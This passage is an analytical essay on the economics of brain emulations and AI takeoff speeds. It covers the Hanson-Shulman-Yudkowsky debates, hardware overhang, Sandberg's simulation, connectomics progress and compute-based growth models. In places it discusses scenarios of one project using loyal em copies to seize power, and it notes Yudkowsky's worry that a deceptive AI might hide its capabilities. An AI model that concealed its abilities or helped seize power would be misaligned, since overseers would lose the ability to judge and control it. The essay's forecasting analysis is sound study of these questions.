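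Shulman also argued that a project that alone knows how to make cost-effective ems gets a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else. If it sells the technology, it risks losing the secret and its monopoly, so even a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to keep improving its ems in private first. Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman agreed, but only if lenders expected to be repaid and governments did not seize the project. Even a well-funded rival would still lack the leader's knowledge of how to make cost-effective ems.

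Hanson gave more weight to innovations leaking to rivals. He thought humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, while farmers and manufacturers gained far smaller leads because other people could copy theirs. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing, who correctly saw early that better computer tools would help people build still better tools. Engelbart's team never turned the idea into a lasting lead. Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the hedge fund Renaissance as examples. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union largely because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from Germany much better.

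If progress is proportional to headcount, a leader needs only a few months. Leaks too slow to harm a software company today might come too late to help the rivals of a project with a million fast engineers. If returns to research fall quickly or the easy savings soon run out, rivals will eventually find the same savings and have time to catch up.

### Copies with shared aims

Ems could also make secrets easier to keep. Shulman argued that a project could scan a few skilled people who share an ideology and make millions of copies that start with exactly the same aims. A government could test the copies' loyalty under every condition it could think of and regularly restore them from an earlier saved state, before their values drifted. He called copying an easy way to build cartels with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

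Hanson thought that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He pointed out that twins quarrel and ideological movements split. He also expected engineers to need some time before they could change human nature much.

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* later examined the pressures that would favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Competition could produce such groups even if none existed at the start.

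His strongest argument against Hanson in 2008 used Hanson's own economy. Suppose a server farm runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who specialises in one language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, outbid the Alices for hardware. The Alices face eviction, which for them means death. They might resist, which would endanger the owners of capital. Hanson's peaceful economy requires them to submit, but if they do, then someone can control ems well enough to use them to seize power.

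Hanson could reply that people who would not fight for a dictator often still obey property laws, even when obeying harms them greatly. That is less convincing for workers who are about to cease to exist than for people with somewhere else to go. An owner could perhaps avoid the problem by saving evicted ems to a file and promising to run them again later, or by letting them retire at very slow speeds, which are cheap until memory becomes the main cost.

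Hanson thought that talk of one project taking over the world was itself dangerous. On 29 November he wrote that people can see any new technology as a total war, and that it becomes one once enough of them do. He wanted em firms to seek profits and trade with one another. In comments on Hanson's 22 November post, Shulman had already argued that an unstable arms race calls for either treaties with inspections or trust in the leading developer, and he preferred treaties. He also could not believe that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands.

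Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted that the answer depends on how much computing power is available when the last obstacle to emulation is overcome. Yudkowsky imagined a country whose ems start a day before anyone else's and run 10,000 times faster than people. In an hour they would live through about a year, which might be enough time to raise their speed to 100,000 times. The next hour would then give them ten more years. But he conceded that if the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would bring no special advantage. Hanson conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly found the last key piece of brain modelling when computers were already very cheap. They disagreed mostly about whether to expect such a hardware overhang, and whether its owner would trade or conquer.

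### How far apart today's developers are

The race between developers of learned AI systems, which get their abilities from training instead of from a brain scan, offers some evidence on leaks and leads, and so far it favours Hanson. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares chatbots by how often people prefer their answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on a rating scale borrowed from chess, which means that voters would prefer the first-placed model's answer to the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time.

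The leading AI companies have remained close. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had the same model score by late November. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that corporate technology departments avoid committing to one model for long so that they can switch as the market shifts.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Both gaps are well within the year that Hanson allowed.

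A gap of 93 days is small while people do most of the research. In that time, the million copies in the earlier example could do 25 times the original ten-year effort if progress were proportional to headcount, or about 80 per cent of it under the square-root rule. Short gaps today are good evidence that knowledge spreads quickly between developers, but weaker evidence that the same gaps would stay harmless once AI did most of the research.

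These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills also reports that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Some people see this as a solution, with outsiders getting access only through products in fields such as science and mathematics.

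The companies are holding these models back because of safety worries, not to outrun competitors, and since two companies have them, neither has the sole knowledge that Shulman assumed. But the effect on incentives is still the one he described. A developer that has decided not to sell its best model loses no sales by using it for its own research, so Hanson's argument from opportunity cost is weak in that case. The companies also no longer need a government or a secret deal with a billionaire to get the hardware. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, compared with the $10 billion a year that a million em engineers would cost in the example.

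## Whether the hardware is already waiting when the first mind runs

Whether an em takeoff begins with a hardware overhang depends on which requirement arrives last. An em cannot run until its builders have a scan, a model of the brain's parts and a large enough computer:

date of the first em = latest of (scan, model, hardware)

If hardware arrives last, the first em takes up nearly all the computing its builders can afford, and every further em has to wait for more or cheaper computers. The growth models then apply from the first day. If the scan or the model arrives last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the first em may have thousands of copies within hours. Hardware then limits growth only after this initial jump.

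### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In their 2010 talk, Shulman and Sandberg applied this reasoning to AI in general. If the software is easy to develop, human-level AI comes early and takeoff at first goes only as fast as chips improve. If the software is hard to develop, AI comes late and takeoff is abrupt. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

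He considered the late, sudden kind more dangerous. After decades of disappointment, few people would be prepared for a breakthrough, and whoever made it would have a large advantage and a reason to cut corners on safety. One remedy would be to slow hardware progress, but he doubted anyone would want to. Another would be to work harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that ems arrive while computing power is still the limiting factor.

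### How large the overhang gets

Suppose computers become good enough to run an em for $1 million, but the software is not ready. If the price of computing halves every h years, a delay of d years multiplies the number of copies the same money can run:

copies = 2^(d/h)

With prices halving every two years, a ten-year delay gives 32 copies (2^5) for the price of one, and a twenty-year delay gives 1,024 (2^10).

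The result depends on which part of the computer limits an em. The table uses Hanson's assumption and recent price trends measured by Epoch AI and by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| What sets the cost of an em | Copies after a 10-year delay | Copies after a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that halves in price every two years | 32 | 1,024 |
| Arithmetic on AI chips, doubling per dollar every 1.7 years | 59 | about 3,500 |
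| Memory capacity, improving 9 to 11.4% a year | 2.4 to 2.9 | 5.6 to 8.7 |
| Memory bandwidth, improving 4.6 to 7.8% a year | 1.6 to 2.1 | 2.5 to 4.5 |

If memory bandwidth is what an em mostly needs, even a twenty-year wait produces almost no overhang.

These figures are copies per dollar, and the effect on the economy also depends on how many computers exist. If the world has $100 billion worth of suitable machines when an em first costs $1 million, they can run 100,000 ems. If the software arrives twenty years later and the world's machines are still worth $100 billion, they can run about 100 million, as many workers as a large country has. The overhang adds those workers once, and after that the em population can grow only as fast as the stock of computers, unless software keeps getting more efficient.

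### Can a late takeoff be smooth?

Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion follows if hardware keeps improving and one missing idea causes the delay. Neither condition has to hold.

In this argument, "late" means late compared with the hardware. If AI takes a long time because hardware improves slowly, computing power is still the last requirement to be met, and the takeoff is gradual whatever the date. A takeoff in 2115 could therefore be early in this sense.

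The computers may also already be in use. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes an overhang as hardware that people can divert to AI. But data centres have paying customers, so a firm that wanted to divert a tenth of the world's chips at once would drive up their price. The higher price would slow a private firm more than a government willing to seize the chips.

Software might instead improve gradually. A program that does a tenth of an office worker's job will attract buyers, and so will a better one two years later. By the time a program can do the whole job, its predecessors may already be using most of the suitable hardware. This is the best answer to Shulman and Sandberg, but it is weaker for ems than for other AI. A law firm has no use for an incomplete emulation of a lawyer, so partial ems would earn little and leave most computers free for the first complete one.

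Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support. That is a fair objection to the idea that the initial jump automatically leads to further ones, but it doesn't apply to the jump itself, which requires only copying.

A late, smooth takeoff is therefore easier to defend than Sandberg suggested, though hardest to defend for ems held up by neuroscience.

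### What the 2008 roadmap expected of hardware

How soon hardware is ready depends on how much of the brain's detail an em must include. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. For most levels, they estimated the number of parts to track, the calculations each part needs and the year when $1 million would buy enough computing to run a human brain at normal speed. They gave two dates for each of these levels, one based on the price trend for supercomputers, which had improved tenfold every 3.7 years, and one based on the trend for ordinary computers, which had improved tenfold every 6.4 years.

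| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
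| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with $1 billion could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other trend. Memory looked like less of a problem, because the roadmap projected that $1 million would buy enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought an em would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first ems might need level 8 or 9, though later ones could work with less. Levels 4 to 6 alone span seven orders of magnitude in computing power and, on the slower trend, 45 years of hardware progress.

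The supercomputer forecast was about 15 years too early, and the forecast for ordinary computers looks about eight years too late. Based on the eight-chip server in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, $1 million in 2026 buys roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second, about a fourteenth of what level 4 requires. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years, $1 million will buy enough for level 4 around 2034.

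Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the factors most likely to delay emulation. They also pointed out that extra funding can easily buy more computers or microscopes but does much less to speed up understanding of the brain. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, billions of dollars in new investment may not shorten the wait much, and hardware will keep improving in the meantime.

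### Sandberg's simulation of the order of arrival

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate which requirement would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. His generated 100,000 possible futures, each in the following way:

1. It picked a level of detail, centred on the detailed electrophysiology of level 5, and calculated the computing needed.
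2. It picked a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It fitted an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on computer performance, so that progress eventually levelled off, and read off when the budget would buy enough.
4. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on brain-scale scanning to begin. Scanning then took about ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience had a much wider spread of 30 years.
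5. It took the latest of the three dates as the arrival of the first em.

In futures where ems arrived, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent of arrivals came before 2040. Hardware was the last of the three requirements to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all futures, computers never became good enough.

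Sandberg also counted how many ems $1 million would buy when the first em arrives, since that is roughly the price at which an em starts to compete with a human worker. If hardware was the last requirement to be met, $1 million bought between a thousandth of an em and one em, depending on the project's budget. At the bottom of that range, the first em needs $1 billion of hardware. If hardware prices halve every two years, that cost takes 20 years to fall to $1 million. In that case, takeoff is so gradual that the first em has almost no economic effect.

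If scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common outcomes were below 1,000 ems per $1 million, but a quarter of cases reached several billion or more. In those extreme cases, the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling computing prices. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

Which technology arrives last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is last, researchers will already be running convincing ems of small animals, and anyone will be able to see that human ems are a matter of cost. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come after a long period without visible progress. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains may supply most of the workers.

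The finding that hardware usually comes last is fragile. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of cases, hardware in 32 and scanning in 17, although the median date barely moved, to 2059. When he replaced the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth, which fitted the long-run trend but ignored the faster progress after 2000, the median moved to 2115. Hardware was then generally last and overhangs were mild. The result was a late and smooth takeoff, a combination he had called hard to defend.

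Sandberg described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses. His guess for neuroscience, which has a wide spread, is the least certain because, as he wrote, nobody can know what kind of problem it is until they have solved much of it. The model is more useful for showing what follows from each order of arrival than for predicting the order.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

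Since then, brain mapping has advanced far in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring diagrams of *C. elegans*, a worm with roughly 300 neurons, and full maps of adult fruit fly brains. In September 2026, Google Research and its partners published the wiring of a male fly's whole brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map so far. In mice, researchers have densely reconstructed about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain. In a human sample of similar size, they have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

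Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Much of the remaining cost is human proofreading, because software that traces neurons through millions of images sometimes splits one cell in two or joins two together. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a Google tool, PATHFINDER, that cuts this labour about 80-fold. But he calculates that the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human wiring diagram to cost $1 billion.

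Simulations have also grown, though size is a poor guide to their quality. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken ten hours. It did not reproduce any particular person's brain, because the team had no human wiring diagram and guessed the connections from an MRI scan. The team also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses.

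Fly models are much smaller but more informative, because they use real wiring. When researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons in a Berkeley model, the resulting activity broadly matched recordings from live flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for how its connections change with experience.

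This is a serious gap for the em economy. A lawyer who can't remember the morning's meeting can't do the job well, and an em that cannot learn would go out of date almost immediately.

### The missing data

According to MxSchons' *Press & Media*, the summary issued with the 2025 report, "Data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms". A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers also need to know how strongly each neuron responds and how that response changes. The best way to learn this is to record a living brain and then map the same one. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half.

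Schons expects whole-brain recording to remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to take the speculative approach of learning from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay from 2026, identifies slow changes as the hardest part. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but learning takes hours or days and depends on proteins and gene activity. Researchers cannot observe the same synapse twice because the microscopes that can resolve individual synapses destroy the tissue.

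The Stanford digital twin project avoids this problem. It will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter. This kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the project would produce a learned model of brain activity rather than an em.

In the terms of Sandberg's model, neuroscience and the enormous job of scanning a human brain now look likely to come last. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Anthropic alone has committed to spend far more on computing power than the tens of billions of dollars that Schons thinks the first human em might cost. Because so much more money is going into AI hardware than into emulation, hardware has become even less likely to come last.

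Schons guesses that a good fly or fish em could exist in three to eight years, a mouse em in the 2030s and a human em by the late 2040s. He calls this optimistic and says the human em could take 20 to 50 years longer. If ems arrive in that order, a delay in neuroscience would not lead to the complete surprise that Sandberg feared. Animal ems would give years of warning, and someone would still have to pay for an industrial effort to scan a person.

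He also expects the first human em to be generic, combining data from many brains, without any particular person's memories. That would weaken Hanson's argument about copying, since nobody could scan an experienced lawyer and have her em working the next day. An employer would have to train a generic em first. If the em could learn, the employer could train it once and copy the result, so the growth mechanism would still work, but with a delay.

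### Would the computers be waiting?

If someone solved the neuroscience today, there would be little overhang for a detailed em. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even 40 million such chips could run only 1,000 to 4,000 ems. If a brain needs just 10^15 operations per second, a single eight-chip server could run about 30. These two figures for the hardware per em differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and whether an overhang already exists depends on which is closer to the truth.

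Suppose an em costs $40,000 an hour now and the missing science arrives in 2048. If costs halve every two years, an em will then cost about $20 an hour. A contract lawyer earning $100,000 a year costs about $50 an hour, so ems would undercut her from the start, and their numbers could jump. If the cost of an em instead falls only as fast as the cost of memory capacity, an em would still cost $3,700 to $6,000 an hour in 2048, and hardware would hold back the em economy for decades more.

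The slower case deserves more weight than it usually gets. Schons reports that large brain simulations spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating, and the Fudan model ran slowly mainly because its GPUs had to wait for signals from one another. Better emulation software or purpose-built chips could reduce these delays, but cheap arithmetic alone does not mean that the hardware for ems is already available.

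### Hanson's forecast that ems would come first

Hanson expected ems to arrive within about a century, but he said in 2016 that the date mattered less to his book than ems arriving before other AI reached human level. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield, and longer to do so in most subfields. Recent demonstrations had persuaded some people that this time was different, but he remembered equally impressive ones from earlier decades.

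He used the forecast to work out how long the em era would last. Three centuries contain about 20 doublings of today's economy. If ems arrived halfway to human-level AI, ten doublings of progress would remain. An economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months, which for fast ems would be at least ten centuries of experience. If half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems rather than from innovation, the era would last twice as long.

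Hanson's forecast about AI has failed. If AI needed two to four centuries of steady progress, it would have covered only 2.5 to 5 per cent of the distance in the decade since 2016. In that decade, AI went from recognising images and playing board games to helping an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mills. AI still cannot do every job, especially manual ones, but Hanson's estimate was far off for language, programming and mathematics. His date for ems may still be right, but he got the order of ems and AI wrong because he extrapolated AI's past pace.

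AI may now help to create ems instead of following them, and PATHFINDER is already an example. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even AI able to do all the intellectual work would need at least about a year to produce a human em. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before experiments on them can begin, and researchers would then have to test the method on mice before preparing and scanning a human brain. The essay also predicts that ems will cost far more than AI systems for the same work. If so, ems would have to outbid those systems for computers, and hardware that looked like an overhang would already have more profitable uses.

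The failed forecast matters less for the growth mechanism than one might expect, because Hanson's equations cover any machine that can replace a worker. Whether or not its software comes from a brain scan, the limits on how fast factories can build robots and chips are the same.

The failure undermines the parts of his scenario that depend on workers being copies of people, such as their wages, loyalties and working lives. It also removes his reason for thinking that only hardware would be left to improve. An em comes with a finished human mind, so its builders can stop doing research and make more copies, while developers of other AI can keep making the mind more capable. Finally, the failure casts doubt on his method. He used past trends to predict both slow progress in AI and an economy that doubles every month, so the prediction of monthly doubling now depends more on the evidence from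 manufacturing.

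## How the emulation model passed into compute-based forecasts

Hanson's growth equations apply to any machine that can replace a worker, so forecasters who doubted that ems would arrive first could still use the equations without the ems. Some cite Hanson's paper and build on it. Others reached similar arithmetic in another way, and their work may only resemble his.

### Faster growth without smarter minds

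Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cited Hanson's growth paper mainly to distinguish it from his own question, which was how much an AI gains by investing its mental work in improving itself. He described the paper as a model of a general economic speed-up in which investors can freely turn computers into skilled workers. The model does not cover minds smarter than any human, or whether such minds could design still smarter ones.

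Yudkowsky compared this return to k, the number that determines whether a nuclear reaction will grow. If k is below one, an AI makes a few improvements and stalls. If k is far above one, the AI rewrites its software or takes over existing computers, and it improves quickly "without the need to build new chip factories first". He called the case where k is just above one "intelligence combustion". In that case, the whole world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does, and growth rises gradually until output takes between a month and a year to double. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

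His reading of the growth paper is fair. Hanson's 18-month doubling time follows from assuming machine workers that are as good as people and get cheaper, so it is not evidence about what happens if they also get smarter.

### Emulations in a footnote

The clearest case of direct influence is Davidson's (2021) report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, in which he asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. He listed Hanson's paper among the few he had studied most closely and based one of his models on it, with help from Trammell and Korinek's restatement. He mentioned ems only in a footnote, alongside artificial wombs, as technologies that could let the population grow with output.

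Davidson's version of the model is simpler than Hanson's:

Y = (AK)^a · L^b · W^(1−a−b)

K is capital, including AI, and A is technology that makes capital more productive. L is a constant human workforce and W is an input in fixed supply, such as land. If machines take over a fraction f of the work, the economy settles at a growth rate of

g = (a + f·b) · g_A / (1 − a − f·b)

If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and technology improves by 3 per cent a year, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year with no automation, 5.6 per cent with half the work automated, 17 per cent with nine-tenths automated, and 27 per cent with all of it automated. Automating the last tenth adds 10 percentage points of growth, almost as much as the 11.4 points added by automating the four-tenths before it.

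Davidson then went further than Hanson's main formula by letting growth speed up research. Until about 1880, he argued, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and this feedback loop ended. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can build more of them as it grows.

Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If capital has the same share, a, in production and in research, the condition is

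a / (1 − a) > 1 − φ

φ measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Davidson used a pessimistic value of −2, based on American research since the 1930s, which makes the right-hand side 3. With capital's share of income at 0.4, the left-hand side is only 0.67. If machines do all the work and land receives a tenth of income, the left-hand side rises to 9, well above 3, and growth accelerates until it reaches some limit outside the model. But the estimate of φ comes from a period when people did the research, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a much larger workforce of machines.

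Davidson put the chance of such growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent. He was doubtful partly because AI might not arrive in time, and the surveys and forecasts he relied on often placed human-level AI in the second half of the century. Progress since then has made those dates look late, at least for mental work. He also took seriously the objection that no large sector was growing at anywhere near 30 per cent a year. Spending on AI chips has since grown much faster than that but, as he warned, small sectors often grow quickly without changing the whole economy's growth.

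### A workforce that grows with investment

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also summarise Hanson's paper as an early attempt to quantify growth with machine workers. But they cite a 2021 argument by Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's report, for the idea of a fast-growing digital workforce. Their model resembles Hanson's, but the citations do not show that they took it from him.

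In their model, investors spend part of each year's output on ordinary capital and part on AI workers. Each AI worker costs c dollars to build. Labour and capital together have constant returns, so doubling both doubles output. If equipment wears out slowly, the economy grows by at least 30 per cent a year when

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c at about $15,000, assuming that a worker needs 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain suggests. A saving rate of 20 per cent is then enough. If a worker needs ten times as much computation, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

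Unlike Hanson's 2001 model, this one allows fast growth even if computers get no cheaper, because it leaves out land and other fixed inputs. It is therefore closer to his later argument about factories that make workers, and both are weaker if an essential input runs short.

Their cost estimate has held up. The eight-chip server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* costs roughly $14,000 per mind, or $3,300 per employee replaced if it runs day and night. At the lower price, the required saving rate falls to about 7 per cent, although faster wear on the chips would raise it.

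All these models share a structure that also describes an em economy:

digital workers = hardware × software efficiency ÷ computation per worker

Computation per worker here assumes software of a fixed date, so that later improvements count only once. If the world's computers can perform 10^23 operations per second and a worker needs 10^15, they can run 100 million workers. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 2023 hardware could support about that many at most.

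### From all jobs at once to one job after another

An em can do every mental job its original could, so the first cheap em competes with people across much of the economy. Learned AI systems, by contrast, have taken over work piecemeal. To account for this, Davidson's second report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them.

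His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, traces the approach to Bio Anchors, a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that used estimates of the brain's computing power. In this approach, AI becomes steadily more capable as developers train it with more effective compute. The length of takeoff then depends on two quantities:

years of takeoff = gap in training compute ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

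with both measured in powers of ten. Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20 per cent, a gap of four. If spending on hardware doubles every year and each dollar buys 50 per cent more computation, hardware grows threefold a year and closes the gap in 8.4 years. If software also becomes twice as efficient every year, effective compute grows sixfold and the wait falls to 5.1 years. Takeoff is shorter still if AI that has automated part of the economy speeds up chip design, software research and investment.

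Davidson's headline estimate for takeoff was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That estimate is more than three years old and relies on a gap that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the model's assumptions online.

Epoch AI later built a broader model, *GATE* (2025), which adds investment decisions and the rest of the economy. It keeps Davidson's gap but lets the user set its size, so it produces a range of scenarios instead of his single estimate. Its description of AI automation credits Moravec and Cotra as well as Davidson. Any influence from Hanson is therefore probably indirect, even though *GATE* again calculates the number of digital workers in each job by dividing the available computation by what one worker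 needs.

In *GATE*, however, the computation per worker rises with the difficulty of the task and falls when developers train a larger model. If a task requires ten times more training than the best model has had, the model may still manage it by using 10 to 100 times the normal computation to run. Beyond some limit, adding more does not help. Developers must therefore divide their computers between training better workers and running more of them, a choice that the owner of a finished em does not face.

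### Paying more to build faster

Hanson's 2001 model let investors buy any number of computers at the going price and receive them at once. *GATE* drops both assumptions. Its hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at around 30 per cent a year, and buyers pay more when they expand quickly. If new purchases add a fraction x to the stock of computers in a year, the average cost rises by a factor of

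[(1 + m·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·m·x)

The parameter m determines how soon bottlenecks begin to matter, and χ determines how steeply costs then rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because chip plants take about two years to build and need specialised equipment. If χ is 3 and m is 1, for example, expanding the stock by 10 per cent in a year costs about 10 per cent more per computer than the basic price. Doubling it costs 2.3 times the basic price per computer, and quadrupling it costs seven times.

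This is more realistic than either a fixed price or a fixed ceiling on production. Governments and firms can pay for more speed, but each further increase costs more. But there is little evidence for any particular value of χ, and a small change in it could add years to a takeoff.

In *GATE*, software improvements also benefit computers already in use, while hardware improvements benefit only new purchases. If software becomes 50 per cent more efficient, every existing computer does 50 per cent more work. A fast takeoff is therefore easier if software is improving, since it does not have to wait for owners to replace their machines.

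In the model, the heat that the Earth can shed also sets an ultimate limit on computing. At 10^15 operations per second per worker, this limit allows about six quadrillion workers, so it would not affect the early years of a takeoff.

Once machines can do every task, *GATE* behaves much like Hanson's factory model, because investment can increase labour and capital together. Growth then tends to level off, because the model holds general technology constant and only computing improves. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its forecasts too low. They could also be too high, because the model assumes that a planner invests for the good of everyone, that training data never runs out, and that manual jobs are no harder to automate than office work of the same complexity. The 2025 version has no wages or interest rates, so it cannot test Hanson's prediction that wages fall to the cost of hardware.

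### Gradualism after Hanson

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist in the debate over takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, explains that Hanson's position came to seem less relevant because machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation. Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others.

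Christiano proposed that a takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a gradual takeoff was likely, but gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

Hanson's own em scenario, in which the economy goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling annually within three years, barely meets this standard. If the change takes the full three years and the growth rate climbs in a straight line, output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the scenario passes. If the growth rate instead multiplies by the same factor each year, output rises by only about 64 per cent in those four years, and the scenario fails. In this debate, "gradual" has always meant slower than an AI that takes over in days.

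Several of the arguments for gradualism do not depend on ems. Inventors can usually build a slightly worse version of a valuable product a little earlier, and that version is worth something too. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it. Competition should also prevent sudden jumps, because firms spending heavily will find any easy change that makes their systems ten times as useful. These arguments apply better to learned AI systems than to ems, since partial ems would earn little.

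Without ems, though, gradualists lost Hanson's reason for expecting hardware to set the pace. They now have to argue that software will improve smoothly too, which Yudkowsky disputed. He pointed out that brains grew gradually from monkeys to chimpanzees to humans, yet only the last step led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, whereas AI companies deliberately optimise for usefulness. This is a good reply, and the essay describes it as persuasive, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's more general point that a smooth benchmark curve does not show at which score a system becomes able to do something new and dangerous.

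He also doubted that economic output would give much warning. Regulators might keep capable systems out of use, as they had with self-driving cars, and a deceptive AI might hide what it could do. The economy could then look normal until very late, even if the underlying technology improved steadily.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated directly, they spent much of the time discussing a world in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected fewer surprises in such a world, and Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that it would come about. Investment has since reached that scale, as the computing commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI show. World output has not yet come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test remains unresolved.

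### The tasks that hold everything back

The main economic objection to all these forecasts is that growth is limited by weak links, in this case the tasks that machines cannot do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this limit into a growth model in 2017. In Davidson's example, machines make unlimited bread and cheese, but a person still has to put the sandwiches together, so output depends on how fast that person works. Such weak links would explain why a century of automation has not raised growth, and why AI might not either.

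The modellers reply that even partial automation could bring a very large one-off increase in output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate it for the case in which machines do their share of tasks in almost unlimited quantities and people all move to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where f is the fraction of tasks left to people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and a lower value means worse bottlenecks.

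| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |

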